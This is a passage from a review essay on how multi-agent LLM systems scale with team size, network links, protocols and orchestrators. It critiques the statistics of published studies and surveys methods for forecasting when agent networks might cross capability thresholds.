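| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Software repairs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Crafting in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis splits naturally into parts. One agent can read the news while another searches company filings and a third looks at operations, whereas a single agent has to do all this in sequence and often covers less. A typical crafting task, by contrast, needs only three actions, which one agent can do alone: look up the recipe, move the materials and craft the object. Teams under an orchestrator spent their budget discussing the job. They gave one agent the recipe to research and another the inventory to check, although the lookup was instant and every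 agent could already see the inventory.

The agents that worked separately did badly for a different reason. Adding independent attempts can't lower pass@n, but here each agent had fewer steps than the single agent, and the system joined their answers without checking which was right.

Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule matched the results for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on software repairs and command-line tasks, but on office tasks, debating teams did slightly better than single agents, even though a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. In the fitted model, the benefit of a larger team falls in a straight line as single-agent success rises, and reaches zero at 45%. The threshold is therefore not a phase transition, and teams whose members succeed 44%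 and 46% of the time should behave almost identically.

### The ceiling at three or four agents

These comparisons cover one increase in size, from a single agent to a small team, so they give no curve. Kim and colleagues argue from the number of turns that the useful limit is three or four agents when the budget is fixed. A turn is one round of reasoning and response, and they fit the total number as

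T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

where n is the number of agents. The formula gives about 24 turns for three agents, 36 for four and 157 for ten. If all teams have 4,800 tokens, ten agents can spend only about 31 tokens on each turn, compared with 667 for the single agents, which took 7.2 turns on average.

This curve rises smoothly, with no special change at three or four agents. The point at which turns become too short to be useful depends on the task. The exponent is also uncertain because the teams used to estimate it differed in structure as well as size. With three agents, for example, separate workers took 11 turns and debating agents took 26.

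The token budgets may not have been equal either. Kim and colleagues say they matched them, but single agents and teams with an orchestrator had nearly the same success rates (46.6% and 46.3%), while single agents achieved about three times as many successes per token. Both results can be true only if the teams used about three times as many tokens.

Kim and colleagues tested team size directly by running two Google models in teams of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and did worse with nine. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, debating teams peaked at a smaller size, and teams with an orchestrator gained little beyond five agents. The best size therefore depends on the model and the protocol, and for at least one model it was about twice the limit inferred from turn counts.

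### Evidence for an inverted U

In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) added agents one at a time, from one to eight. The agents spoke in a fixed order for three rounds, and each saw everything said so far. The first agent then wrote the answer. All agents in a team used the same model but had different personalities, beliefs and areas of expertise.

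With small models (7 or 8 billion parameters), extra agents lowered accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that with larger models (70 or 72 billion), performance rises while agents correct one another, then falls as repetition and conflicting arguments accumulate. More agents also meant more text to read, which could have caused the decline by itself, so they padded the conversations with neutral filler to give teams of every size equally long inputs. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on abstract algebra still rose from 60.78% with two agents to 72.55% with four, then fell to 64.71% with eight.

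But each subject had only 17 questions, which the teams answered three times. Those percentages correspond to 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51, so the decline after the peak is four answers. Differences of this size can easily arise by chance.

The steepest change in the study came when Li and colleagues had agents based on Llama 3.1 70B debate in a group chat. Accuracy on abstract algebra was 75% with four and five agents but fell 25 points to 50% with six. Neither score is possible with 17 questions or 51 answers. The scores would fit 12 and 8 correct answers out of 16, and if so, the large drop after adding one agent was a difference of only four questions.

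The shapes of the performance curves also varied more than the conclusion suggests. In philosophy, the same Llama model got worse as the team grew, then partly recovered at eight agents. Li and colleagues found that teams of four and five lost track of the question while exchanging apologies and praise, but in the team of eight the correct answer still won because so many agents repeated it. In the group chat, the philosophy score fell without recovering. The inverted U depends partly on how it is defined, because Li and colleagues apply the term only to systems in which at least two team sizes do as well as a single agent.

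### Hundreds of agents on easy tasks

Performance can stay about the same as teams grow. In Dochkina (2026), *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, agents based on GPT-4.1-mini worked on business tasks, and another model scored the results on a scale from 0.25 to 1. With fixed roles, quality was 0.954 for 8 agents, 0.952 for 16, 0.955 for 32 and 0.949 for 64. When agents chose their own roles, it was 0.964 for 64 agents, 0.962 for 96, 0.958 for 128 and 0.967 for 256. The differences among the last four scores were well within what chance would produce.

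These scores are so close to the maximum that the experiment could have revealed a collapse but not a large gain. The judge gave up to four points each for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness, so a score of 0.96 is more than 15 points out of 16. The runs with 64 to 256 agents also used only the easiest tasks, such as reviewing the security of a software interface in three to five steps. Comparing team sizes on the two hardest levels would have been more informative, because teams of eight based on the same model scored between 0.50 and 0.72 there, depending on the protocol.

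Many of the agents may also have done little work. With fixed roles, the teams used 3,164 tokens with 8 agents and 3,537 with 64. If these figures cover the whole team, the average fell from nearly 400 tokens per agent to 55, or about 40 words. In the self-organising team of 256, about 45% of the agents chose to do nothing. Dochkina treats this as a way to save money, and it probably explains why the overhead that hurt smaller teams elsewhere did no damage here. But the number of agents on the horizontal axis is therefore much larger than the number at work.

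### When the problem grows with the network

In *AGENTSNET*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) found that performance declined steeply in networks of 20 to 100 agents. The agents could message only their neighbours and had to solve problems from distributed computing, such as choosing exactly one leader or sorting themselves into groups so that no two neighbours shared a group. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the share of problems solved fell smoothly as the network grew and was close to zero at 100 agents.

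This doesn't show that extra agents made the network worse at a given job, because the job grew too. A network of 100 has to place 100 agents in groups, and one mistake counts as failure. As with handoffs, if each agent were independently right 95% of the time, a network of 20 would succeed 36% of the time, but a network of 100 would succeed only 0.6% of the time. The actual errors were less independent than that. Grötschla and colleagues found that agents often settled on a strategy too late to carry it out, followed a strategy without telling their neighbours, or accepted false information about the network.

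The network size at which success disappears probably also depends on the model. In networks of 4 to 16 agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 48% of the problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 80%, but only Gemini 2.0 Flash was tested in larger networks.

*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, a 2026 review by Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, concludes that performance rises and then falls as a group grows, among AI agents as among people. For AI agents, the review relies on AgentsNet and on a study that found diminishing returns. Neither establishes a peak, because performance still rises under diminishing returns, and AgentsNet made the problem harder as it added agents.

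### Cost per agent and the mythical man-month

Frederick Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a software project can make it less productive. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) looked for a similar effect in teams of 1 to 32 agents that built web applications with a model from Moonshot. In eight projects, the number of tokens per agent fell until the team had roughly eight members and then rose.

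Wu and colleagues call this size the empirical optimum, but tokens per agent is an odd quantity to minimise. The total number of tokens kept rising as the team grew, so the cheapest team had one agent. A U shape can appear whenever a project has a fixed cost that agents share and a coordination cost that grows quickly. Suppose planning costs F tokens, each agent's own work costs c, and coordination costs dn². The cost per agent is then

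F/n + c + dn

which is lowest at n = √(F/d). If F is 64 times d, that is eight agents. The total, F + cn + dn², rises smoothly throughout, and nothing changes abruptly at eight.

The curve also doesn't show how successful the teams were. Wu and colleagues measured how much of each application worked, but only to compare coordination systems, not team sizes. A team of 16 might have produced much better or much worse software than a team of eight.

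### Changing the links but not the number of agents

Adding agents usually changes the links between them as well. To separate the two, *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) always used 16 agents with three neighbours each. It repeated a 2012 experiment by Mason and Watts in which groups of people searched a hidden landscape for its peak. The landscape was a 101-by-101 grid of cells, each worth up to 100 points. In each of 15 rounds, every agent chose a cell, learned its value and saw what its neighbours had found.

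The eight networks had the same number of links in different arrangements, so the average distance between two agents ranged from 2.20 to 3.87 steps. Mason and Watts had found that people scored higher in networks with shorter distances. With agents based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, distance at first made no reliable difference to scores. Almost every agent had started in the exact centre of the grid (7,677 of 7,680 first choices), so neighbours had nothing new to tell one another.

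He, Kuhlman and Deng then added one sentence to the first-round prompt, telling agents to pick their first cell at random. Shorter distances now helped slightly. Each additional step of average distance lowered the score by 1.37 points, a difference of about 2.3 points over the whole range. The added sentence raised the average score by 9.4 points.

The shape of the network mattered little because the agents copied one another so much. In 86% of cases, an agent with the new prompt chose a cell within three units of one a neighbour had just tried, compared with 54% for people. By the last round, most agents were in the same small area, and the network's shape no longer affected their scores.

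The experiment wasn't designed to reveal a connectivity threshold. In all eight networks, agents had an average of three links, and any agent's discovery could eventually reach every other agent. The experiment showed that rearranging links had a small effect, but it didn't vary the average number of links.

There is less evidence on how the number of links affects performance. Qian and colleagues report that denser MacNet networks did better on average, but random networks beat fully connected ones despite having fewer links, and layered networks did worst. Hemmatian and colleagues conclude from this and other work that moderately sparse networks usually do best, because they spread useful information without sending every error to every agent. This suggests that performance changes gradually around an optimum rather than jumping at a threshold.

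Kim and colleagues measured messages instead of links. They report that success rises with the logarithm of c, the number of messages per turn:

S = 0.73 + 0.28 ln(c)

The formula fits debating teams and teams with an orchestrator, which sent about 0.4 messages per turn and succeeded 46% to 48% of the time. It predicts 33% for hybrid teams, which sent 0.24 messages per turn, but they succeeded 45% of the time. The shape of the curve is hard to infer from only three types of team that communicate. The search experiments of Zheng and colleagues, which varied the number of each agent's neighbours from 0 to 39 in teams of 40, are still the closest to a proper test of rising connectivity, though their tasks were small and artificial.

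### Laboratory teams of about a thousand

AI companies also run very large teams of agents, but usually to finish a project rather than to measure how performance changes with team size. Anthropic's two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, one by dozens of agents and one by 1,000, come closest to a comparison, although too much else changed between them to isolate the effect of size.

Both teams completed the proof, so the success rate is no evidence of a new capability at 1,000 agents. The larger team was faster and wrote a third as many tokens. If "dozens" means about 50, its average agent wrote roughly a sixtieth as much as one in the first run. That looks more like saving time by spreading work over many agents than like suddenly gaining a new capability.

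A single success at one size shows even less. If 1,000 agents searched a set of scientific databases and found something new, that wouldn't show whether 100 would have failed. Ten times as many agents may just search the same databases in a tenth of the time.

### The sizes that nobody has compared

| Study | Team sizes | Budget as the team grew | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | 1 to 64 nodes (up to 2,080 agents) | Grew, in some networks with the square of the size | S-shaped on a logarithmic axis, possibly concave on an ordinary one |
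| Kim and colleagues | 1 to 4, and 1 to 9 for two models | Meant to be equal, but teams probably used more | Gains or losses depending on the task, with a peak that depended on the model |
| Li and colleagues | 1 to 8 | Grew roughly with the square of the size | Inverted U in some cases, with very few questions |
| Dochkina | 8 to 64, and 64 to 256 | Almost constant from 8 to 64 | Flat, near the maximum score |
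| Grötschla and colleagues | 20 to 100 | Grew, along with the problem | Smooth fall to nearly zero |
| Wu and colleagues | 1 to 32 | Grew | U-shaped cost per agent, no curve for success |
| He, Kuhlman and Deng | 16, in eight networks | Constant number of choices | Small gain from shorter distances |
| Anthropic's Fermat proofs | Dozens, then 1,000 | Not controlled | No curve |

None of these studies found a convincing jump in what a team could do, but few of them could have detected one. Only Li and colleagues added agents one by one, and they stopped at eight. Between 9 and 256 agents, no study in the table measured success on a fixed set of hard tasks with the same budget for every team, so a sudden improvement at 40 agents, for example, could easily have been missed. Above 256, the table includes only MacNet's largest networks, whose workload grew with their size, and Anthropic's second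 Fermat proof.

The choice of models also limits this evidence. GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash are far weaker than the agents that companies now run in teams of 1,000, and a team of weak agents may fail for reasons that no longer apply. With current agents, performance might keep improving well beyond the team sizes at which it declined in these tests, or a single agent might do so well that a team adds little.

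A useful test would also need many more tasks than most of these studies used. If a team succeeds about half the time, researchers need roughly 450 tasks at each size to distinguish a jump of 10 percentage points from chance with reasonable confidence. Kim and colleagues used 20 tasks per configuration for software repairs and command-line work, which left an uncertainty of about 20 points either way. Testing every team size from 1 to 100 on 450 tasks would take 45,000 team runs, so a practical experiment would start with widely spaced sizes, then test sizes in between wherever the success rate changed quickly.

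## Whether a better protocol or orchestrator can cause a jump

A team of agents can improve by gaining members or by changing its protocol, the rules its members work under. Suppose a team of 100 agents solves 30% of a set of tasks, and every ten extra agents add one percentage point. Under another protocol, the same 100 agents would solve 70%, a gain that would take 400 more agents at the old rate. Adding agents moves the team along a curve of success against size, while changing the protocol moves it to a different curve. Both curves can be smooth, but success still jumps by 40 points when the developer switches protocols.

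A jump caused by a better protocol or orchestrator isn't a phase transition, because it doesn't happen at a critical size or number of links. It appears only when capability is plotted against time, and it can't be predicted from the old curve of capability against size. The improvement can also depend on size, so a protocol that helps only teams of more than 50 agents would look useless in a trial with five.

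*Distributional AGI Safety* describes this as the sudden route to patchwork AGI and adds that either a person or an automated process might introduce the new orchestrator.

### The equal-budget ladder

New protocols often use more tokens, and extra tokens improve results even without interaction. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He and colleagues therefore compare groups with independent agents that cost the same. If a group spends k tokens on a task and one independent agent spends c₁ on average, the group's budget is worth

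n_B = k / c₁

independent agents. A group reaches level 1 if it beats a single agent, level 2 if it also beats a majority vote of n_B independent agents, and level 3 if it also beats their pass@n. No method of choosing among independent answers can beat pass@n, so a group at level 3 must owe some of its correct answers to interaction.

Level 3 is very hard to reach when every agent sees the whole question. On a set of graduate-level science questions, four agents based on Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, scored 91% using a shared message board. With the same number of tokens, at least one of about four independent agents was right 95% of the time. He et al. tested three existing methods with a 9-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks, and none beat a vote with the same budget. On software repairs, a coordinator that delegated work to other agents scored 36 points lower than the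 vote, so a new orchestrator can also move a team to a lower curve.

Interaction can help more when each agent holds different facts. In HiddenBench, a set of 65 decisions with three options each, all agents get some shared facts that point to a wrong option. Each agent also gets private facts, and the right option becomes clear only when the group combines them. An agent working alone usually picks a wrong option, which keeps pass@n low. The table shows results for four 27B agents.

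| How the agents communicated | Accuracy | Budget in independent agents | Pass@n for that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared message board | 37% | 8.6 | 70% |
| Two rounds of debate | 69% | 8.8 | 70% |
| Three rounds, with a hint that the facts were split | 84% | 11.1 | 73% |
| Shared record of everyone's facts, with comments | 88% | 7.9 | 69% |
| Forwarding of private facts only | 96% | 6.2 | 65% |
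| Shared record and forwarding | 97% | 6.0 | 64% |

He et al. say that forwarding beats pass@n by about a third in the last two rows, meaning 31 to 33 percentage points. The gap between the message board and forwarding matters more for the question of jumps. The same four agents scored 37% with the message board and 96% with forwarding, which also used fewer tokens. Adding independent agents would have achieved much less. On a slightly smaller set of the tasks, pass@n was only 86% with 44 agents, and to reach even that score, a group would have had to recognise the right answer.

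The debates did worse than forwarding because agents passed on conclusions they had drawn from partial facts, and other agents adopted those conclusions. With forwarding, agents received the facts themselves.

HiddenBench is close to an ideal case for interaction between agents, because its tasks mislead any agent that sees only part of the evidence. A single agent with all the facts and the same budget scored 94%. Forwarding therefore did little more than make up for dividing the facts among agents, and an owner who could give every fact to one agent wouldn't need the protocol.

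He and colleagues found a similar gap on questions whose answers were scattered over documents that every agent could open. Each agent could take only 12 actions, too few to read everything relevant. Four agents that organised themselves often opened the same documents and got 20% of the questions right. When they followed a prompt, written by the same model, that divided up the reading, they got 86% right with slightly fewer tokens. This is very close to an overnight jump, because the only change was a page of instructions. But He and colleagues kept only questions that a single agent with the same limit answered correctly at most once in four attempts, so teamwork had a lot of room to raise the score.

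### Agents that organise themselves

Agents can also find a better arrangement themselves. In another version of HiddenBench, each agent could read only one message but could give this allowance to another agent. In about a third of the runs with 27B agents, one agent collected enough allowances to read everything and became a hub. Accuracy was 50% when agents couldn't transfer allowances and 68% when they could. It rose to 82% when the agents could also plan before reading, close to the 86% reached with a hub that the researchers had designed.

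The self-organising groups used as many tokens as about 21 independent agents, with roughly two thirds going to negotiating or waiting, so they stayed at level 2. He and colleagues then had the model write instructions for its own group from the rules of the task, and the instructions described the same kind of hub. On the 56 tasks where both versions ran, accuracy rose from 69% to 88%, while token use fell from the equivalent of 23 independent agents to nine. That put the group at level 3, but the comparison is approximate because the two sets of runs came from different batches.

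A good arrangement may therefore be hard to discover but take almost no effort to copy. Once one group has found it, a developer can give the instructions to thousands of other groups in an afternoon.

The ability to form hubs seems to appear abruptly as models get larger. Hubs never appeared with the 4B and 9B models, and agents transferred allowances in at most 2.4% of those runs, compared with 61% at 27B. All-or-nothing scoring of hubs can't explain this, because transfers were also rare in the smaller models. But the experiment included no model of the same type between 9B and 27B. Two models from other companies, one with 120 billion parameters, also rarely or never formed hubs, so training may matter as much as size.

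### Generations that learn from their own teamwork

Training can also improve a group's teamwork. He et al. had four 9B agents do tasks together, used an automatic check to select good outputs, and trained the model on those outputs to produce the next generation. They released a new generation only if it beat the previous one by a set margin on fresh tasks. The table shows the gain in each round on PlanBench (planning how to rearrange blocks), HiddenBench-style tasks, and Hanabi, a cooperative card game scored out of 25. Brackets mark unreleased candidates.

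| Round | PlanBench (points) | HiddenBench (points) | Hanabi (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +29.5 | +20.3 | +0.68 |
| 2 | +8.0 | +4.4 | (+0.04) |
| 3 | +2.4 | (+0.1) | (−0.09) |
| 4 | +2.1 | +4.4 | (−0.01) |
| 5 | – | +6.5 | (not recorded) |
| 6 | – | (+0.1) | +2.36 |
| 7 | – | +4.6 | +1.10 |
| 8 | – | (+1.5) | +0.21 |
| 9 | – | – | +0.09 |
| 10 | – | – | +0.13 |

PlanBench scores rose sharply at first, then by smaller amounts. HiddenBench scores also rose most in the first round, then increased unevenly. Part of this step-like pattern comes from the release rule, which held back any HiddenBench candidate that gained 2.6 points or less, including one that gained 1.5.

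Hanabi comes closest to a jump, with four flat rounds before a large gain. A team that loses all its lives scores zero, however many cards it has played. The original agents lost all their lives in every game, the first trained generation in 56% of games, and the second in none. The first generation's gain therefore came mostly from greater caution, and the average number of cards played fell from 1.36 to 1.21. The second generation averaged 2.95 cards. About three quarters of the jump remains when cards are counted instead of points, so all-or-nothing scoring explains only part of it.

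The ladder's levels can also make steady progress look like a jump. On held-out tasks similar to HiddenBench, the 9B group's accuracy was 25 points below pass@n before training, 3 points below after one generation and 16 points above after two. The group reached level 3 only after the second generation, although the first brought a slightly larger gain.

Some of this improvement came from better individual agents. On PlanBench, a single agent's first draft improved from 37% to 67%, and fewer answers hit the length limit. Other runs show a change in teamwork more clearly. After one generation of training on tasks with the facts split among agents, agents that received every fact were no more accurate than before (93%), but groups with split facts gained 18 points on tasks that agents of both generations could solve alone.

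### What communication can speed up

Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, worked out mathematically what a change of protocol can achieve. They divide an input of length N equally among w agents and distinguish the total work from the depth, which is the longest chain of steps that must run in sequence and roughly corresponds to the time the job takes.

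Communication provably can't reduce total work by more than a constant factor. One agent can simulate a team by taking each member's steps in turn, so a protocol that saved much more work would save it for a single agent too. How much time a team saves depends on the task.

Finding one item in a long list needs almost no communication. Each agent searches its own part, and the one that finds the item reports it. The team can search a longer list than one agent could, but the depth was already small.

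Agents can track a changing state much faster by dividing the work. For example, to find whether a string of N zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, each of w agents checks its own section, and then pairs of agents combine their results until one remains. The depth, or number of sequential steps, is about N/w + log₂ w, ignoring constant factors. For a string of 1,024 digits, that is 1,024 steps for one agent, 37 for 32 agents and 11 for 1,024 agents. The depth falls smoothly as agents are added, with diminishing returns.

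In the worst case, adding agents does not speed up questions such as "Who is the boss of the friend of George?", because one agent has to identify the friend before any agent can look up the boss. A question with k such links takes about k rounds, and also about k messages if different agents hold the facts.

The choice of protocol can matter far more than the number of agents. For the odd-or-even task, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared pairwise combination with a majority vote among agents that each see the whole string, allowing both only a short chain of reasoning. Pairwise combination needs N agents, while majority voting needs a number that grows exponentially with some power of N, so for long strings no realistic number of extra voters can make up for the worse protocol.

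A better protocol could cause a jump by bringing a job within a deadline or a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) for the first time. One agent with enough time and a large enough context window could do anything a new protocol makes possible, but in practice both are limited. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues asked Llama models to find a fact in a long document, agents that each read the whole document and then voted on the answer did worse as it got longer, while a team that divided it up stayed accurate.

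### Before and after a new orchestrator

There are few good before-and-after measurements of orchestrators, but *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) comes fairly close to one. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, a team of 8B agents matched a single 32B agent when the orchestrator could reason before delegating. Without that reasoning, teams did better than single 8B agents on some benchmarks and worse on others. Letting the orchestrator reason thus helped about as much as using a model four times larger.

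Researchers have collected more data on harnesses, the software that gives a single model its instructions and tools and manages its context. An orchestrator does similar work for a group, so this evidence bears on orchestrators only indirectly. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used harnesses and repeated runs unchanged. On 45 hard programming tasks, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. On a larger set, most differences between harnesses were at most 5 points. But one harness scored 8 to 9 points below the others with one model and 14 points above one of them with another model, so an upgrade that helps one set of agents can hurt another.

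Public leaderboards suggest larger effects. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that results for the same model in different harnesses typically spanned 15.6 points, and nearly 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These entries came from different teams at different times, so the spread may also reflect differences in effort and tuning.

In controlled tests, a new harness can cause a jump by removing a severe limit. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave a model a context window of only 20,480 tokens. A harness that shortened old tool results and responded when work stalled raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. By contrast, *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) followed 35 successive releases of one harness with the same model and found that token use nearly doubled with no overall gain in success. Routine upgrades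 are therefore unlikely to cause jumps.

### Shared standards

A shared standard could affect a whole network, not just one team. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives models a common way to use tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents find one another and delegate work. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls such standards a critical enabler of patchwork AGI and suggests they may matter as much as the skills of individual agents.

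*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao et al., 2025) tested models on ordinary computer tasks with and without MCP tools. With the tools, success rose from 8.3% to 20.4% for OpenAI's o3 with a limit of 15 steps, and from 40.1% to 43.3% for Claude 4 Sonnet with a limit of 50. But the tools themselves, rather than the protocol, could explain both gains. For example, one tool installs a program extension in one step instead of the four or more needed with a mouse and keyboard, and it would save those steps under any protocol. Jia and colleagues also built some of the tools from code that had solved the benchmark's own tasks, though they removed tools that were useful for only one task.

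*Help or Hurdle?* (Song, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite effect: MCP tools lowered accuracy by an average of 9.5% across six models and multiplied the text the models had to read by 3 to 236. Most of the tests were exam questions, reading tasks and short programs that a model can often do unaided, so the retrieved text was often a distraction.

*ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2025) kept the agents the same and changed only their communication protocol. On GAIA, teams completed an average of 9.3 tasks with A2A and 7.3 with the next best protocol. In a test of 1,000 requests, the slowest protocol took 36.5% longer than the fastest. These differences are useful to a developer choosing a protocol, but they fall far short of a new capability.

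None of these studies isolates the effect of using a shared standard instead of custom links. That would require testing the same agents and tools with each. Even this test would miss the main effect that *Distributional AGI Safety* predicts, that many more agents will work together if they are easier to connect. Measuring that effect would require data from a real network before and after a standard spread through it.

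### Reasons to expect slower change

New arrangements take time to spread. *Distributional AGI Safety* itself notes that electricity and information technology at first lowered measured productivity while firms reorganised. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) reports that developers had widely adopted MCP about a year after its release but still struggled with long prompts, insecure storage of passwords and poor support for many users at once.

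This argument is good for open networks with many owners, but weak when one company runs all the agents, because the company can update them together.

Gradual adoption of a standard can also cross a connectivity threshold. Suppose agents in a large random network have five potential partners on average, and a link works only if both sides have adopted the standard. If a share s of agents has adopted it, each adopter has 5s working links on average. A giant component, a connected group containing a sizable share of all agents, appears when this number passes 1, at 20% adoption. It contains about 17% of all agents at 30% adoption and 32% at 40%. Connectivity would rise quickly after a long period in which the standard had little visible effect.

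Gains also depend heavily on the task, as Kim and colleagues found when they compared financial analysis with crafting in Minecraft. The results of He and colleagues and the proofs by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues help explain why. A new protocol helps most when agents hold different facts or can divide up the work. It would therefore raise average success across a broad range of tasks much less than success on the tasks that suit it. Even if the average rose only slightly, success on one dangerous task could still jump by a large amount.

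Stronger models may also make orchestrators less useful. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the advantage of teams over single agents shrank as models improved. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports that separating planning from execution helped weaker models modestly but made almost no difference with Claude Opus 4.6, which seemed to do the planning itself. The HiddenBench results fit this pattern. Forwarding raised accuracy by 55 points for 9B agents, compared with a two-round debate in which agents knew the facts were split. It raised accuracy by only 18 points for 27B agents, whose debates were already much better.

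*PublicAgent* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from a system of specialised agents that analysed public data. Its strongest model benefited as much as the weaker ones, and the complete system beat versions with one agent removed in 97.5% of comparisons. But a system is likely to do worse without a part it was designed around, and these comparisons don't show how a single strong agent with its own tools would have done.

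Better models can't replace communication when no single agent can access all the facts, for example because different companies hold them. In the HiddenBench training runs, the group's accuracy rose from 51% to 89% over five generations, but the accuracy of an agent working alone with only its share of the facts stayed below 18%.

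## Forecasting when a network will cross a threshold

Past scores are a good guide to an agent network's future capability if that capability grows smoothly. They are a poor guide if the network is approaching a real threshold, and nearly useless if the change will come from an orchestrator that nobody has released yet.

### Extrapolating a smooth curve

Suppose a team solves 30% of a set of tasks with 10 agents, 35% with 20, 40% with 40 and 45% with 80. Each doubling adds five points, so a straight line on a logarithmic axis predicts 60% with 640 agents and 80% with 10,240. If each result comes from 400 fresh tasks, sampling error alone gives the line a 95% confidence interval of about ±4 points at 80 agents, ±6 at 160, ±10 at 640 and ±18 at 10,240.

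The uncertainty looks much larger when forecasting the size at which the team will reach 60% success. The best estimate is 640 agents, but the data are consistent with anything from about 250 to 6,000, because the line is so shallow that a few percentage points of success correspond to several doublings of team size.

The line may also be the wrong shape. A curve in which the failure rate falls by 7.7% with each doubling fits all four results to within half a percentage point, but it predicts a success rate of 69% at 10,240 agents, instead of the line's 80%, and doesn't reach 60% until about 1,250 agents. No practical test on teams of 10 to 80 could tell the two curves apart. A careful forecaster would try several curves, extrapolate by only a few doublings, and refit the curves after each test of a larger team.

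### Counting very rare successes

If only the score jumps, the forecaster should track the smoothly changing quantity that determines it. In a chain of k handoffs, that quantity is the reliability of each handoff, r, and the chain's success rate is r^k. When nobody can list the steps, the next best option is to measure the whole job's success rate while that rate is still very low.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) did this for single models that are now long out of date. In its method, PassUntil, a model attempts a problem until it has succeeded once or twice, up to about 100,000 attempts. Its success rate is estimated as successes divided by attempts. Small models that scored zero on ordinary tests succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and the rate rose steadily with model size.

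The extrapolation used much the same formula as Schaeffer and colleagues, in which each tenfold increase in model size shrinks the negative logarithm of the success rate by the same proportion. If one model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and a model ten times larger succeeds once in 1,000, the negative logarithm falls by 40%, from 11.5 to 6.9. Three more tenfold increases would raise the success rate to 1.6%, then 8%, then 22%. The measurements don't have to be precise. If the first model's true success rate were twice as high, the 8% forecast would fall to 6%.

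Hu and colleagues predicted the programming score of a 2.4-billion-parameter model before training it, and missed by 0.05%. But on some tasks success rates rose faster than their formula predicted, so a forecast would have been too low. The method also fails on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide small improvements.

Cost is the main obstacle to heavy sampling with teams. If one run of a large team costs $100, 100,000 attempts cost $10 million. Heavy sampling is more practical for small teams or for a single difficult stage of a job.

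### Training weaker models on the task

Another approach is to bring the ability forward. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that if they trained a model directly on a task, it began to beat guessing at an earlier stage of its general training than it would have done otherwise. More examples moved this point earlier still. They described the point by the model's pre-training loss E, which depends on the number of examples D:

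E(D) = k · (ln D)^α + C

They fitted the constants k, α and C to models that still guessed when given only a prompt. Then they reduced D to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt to predict the loss at which a model given only a prompt should start to succeed. On four standard benchmarks the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss, and in some cases it worked for models with four times the training compute of those tested.

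A developer could try the same with teams, giving small teams different amounts of practice and extrapolating to teams with no practice. Practice improved teamwork a lot in the experiments by He and colleagues, but nobody seems to have checked whether this predicts what larger, unpractised teams can do. Berti and colleagues describe an alternative, proxy tasks, which need fewer resources. These are simpler tests whose results correlate strongly with abilities that appear later.

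More recently, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) looked for warning signs inside 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting conditions. Each model learned to continue a repeated sequence by finding the current word earlier in the text and copying what followed it. A simpler component, which attends to the previous word, always formed first. Its timing predicted almost perfectly when the full ability would appear (a rank correlation of 0.977), typically 975 training steps ahead. The training loss ranked the runs equally well but only 50 steps ahead, so it did little more than detect the change as it happened.

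Howe also checked for false alarms, which earlier similar studies hadn't done. In an artificial language where attending to the previous word was useful on its own, the component formed in all ten runs in which the full ability could not develop, so relying on it alone would have given a false alarm each time. A rule that also required early signs of the ability in the model's behaviour gave no false alarms. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the 975-step lead, so that figure does not apply generally. Across 80 runs, the warning came about 84% of the way through the time the ability took to appear.

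These results cover one well-understood ability in very small models. The equivalent for a network of agents would be a structure that has to form before the ability can appear, and few such structures are known.

### Measuring the distance to a critical point

Below a real threshold, success can stay near zero for years, and a longer record of failures adds little to a forecast of when the network will cross. The useful measure is the network's distance from the critical point. That point is a mean degree of 1 for a giant component in a random network, and r = 1 for a shared search, where r is the factor by which wrong hypotheses multiply in each round.

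In the earlier search example, where the critical communication degree is 6.6, r is 1.62 when each agent has two neighbours and 1.31 when it has four. The logarithm of r falls by the same amount with each added neighbour, so a straight line through the logarithms of these two measurements reaches zero, where r = 1, at 6.6 neighbours. A forecaster could therefore predict the critical degree without having seen a successful search.

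Forecasting a threshold works only if the forecaster has identified the right mechanism. A network far above the threshold for a giant component may still be just below the threshold for a 3-core. The formula for the critical point can also be badly wrong for real agents. When one language model chose which results to report, Zheng and colleagues measured a critical degree of about 17 instead of the predicted 6.

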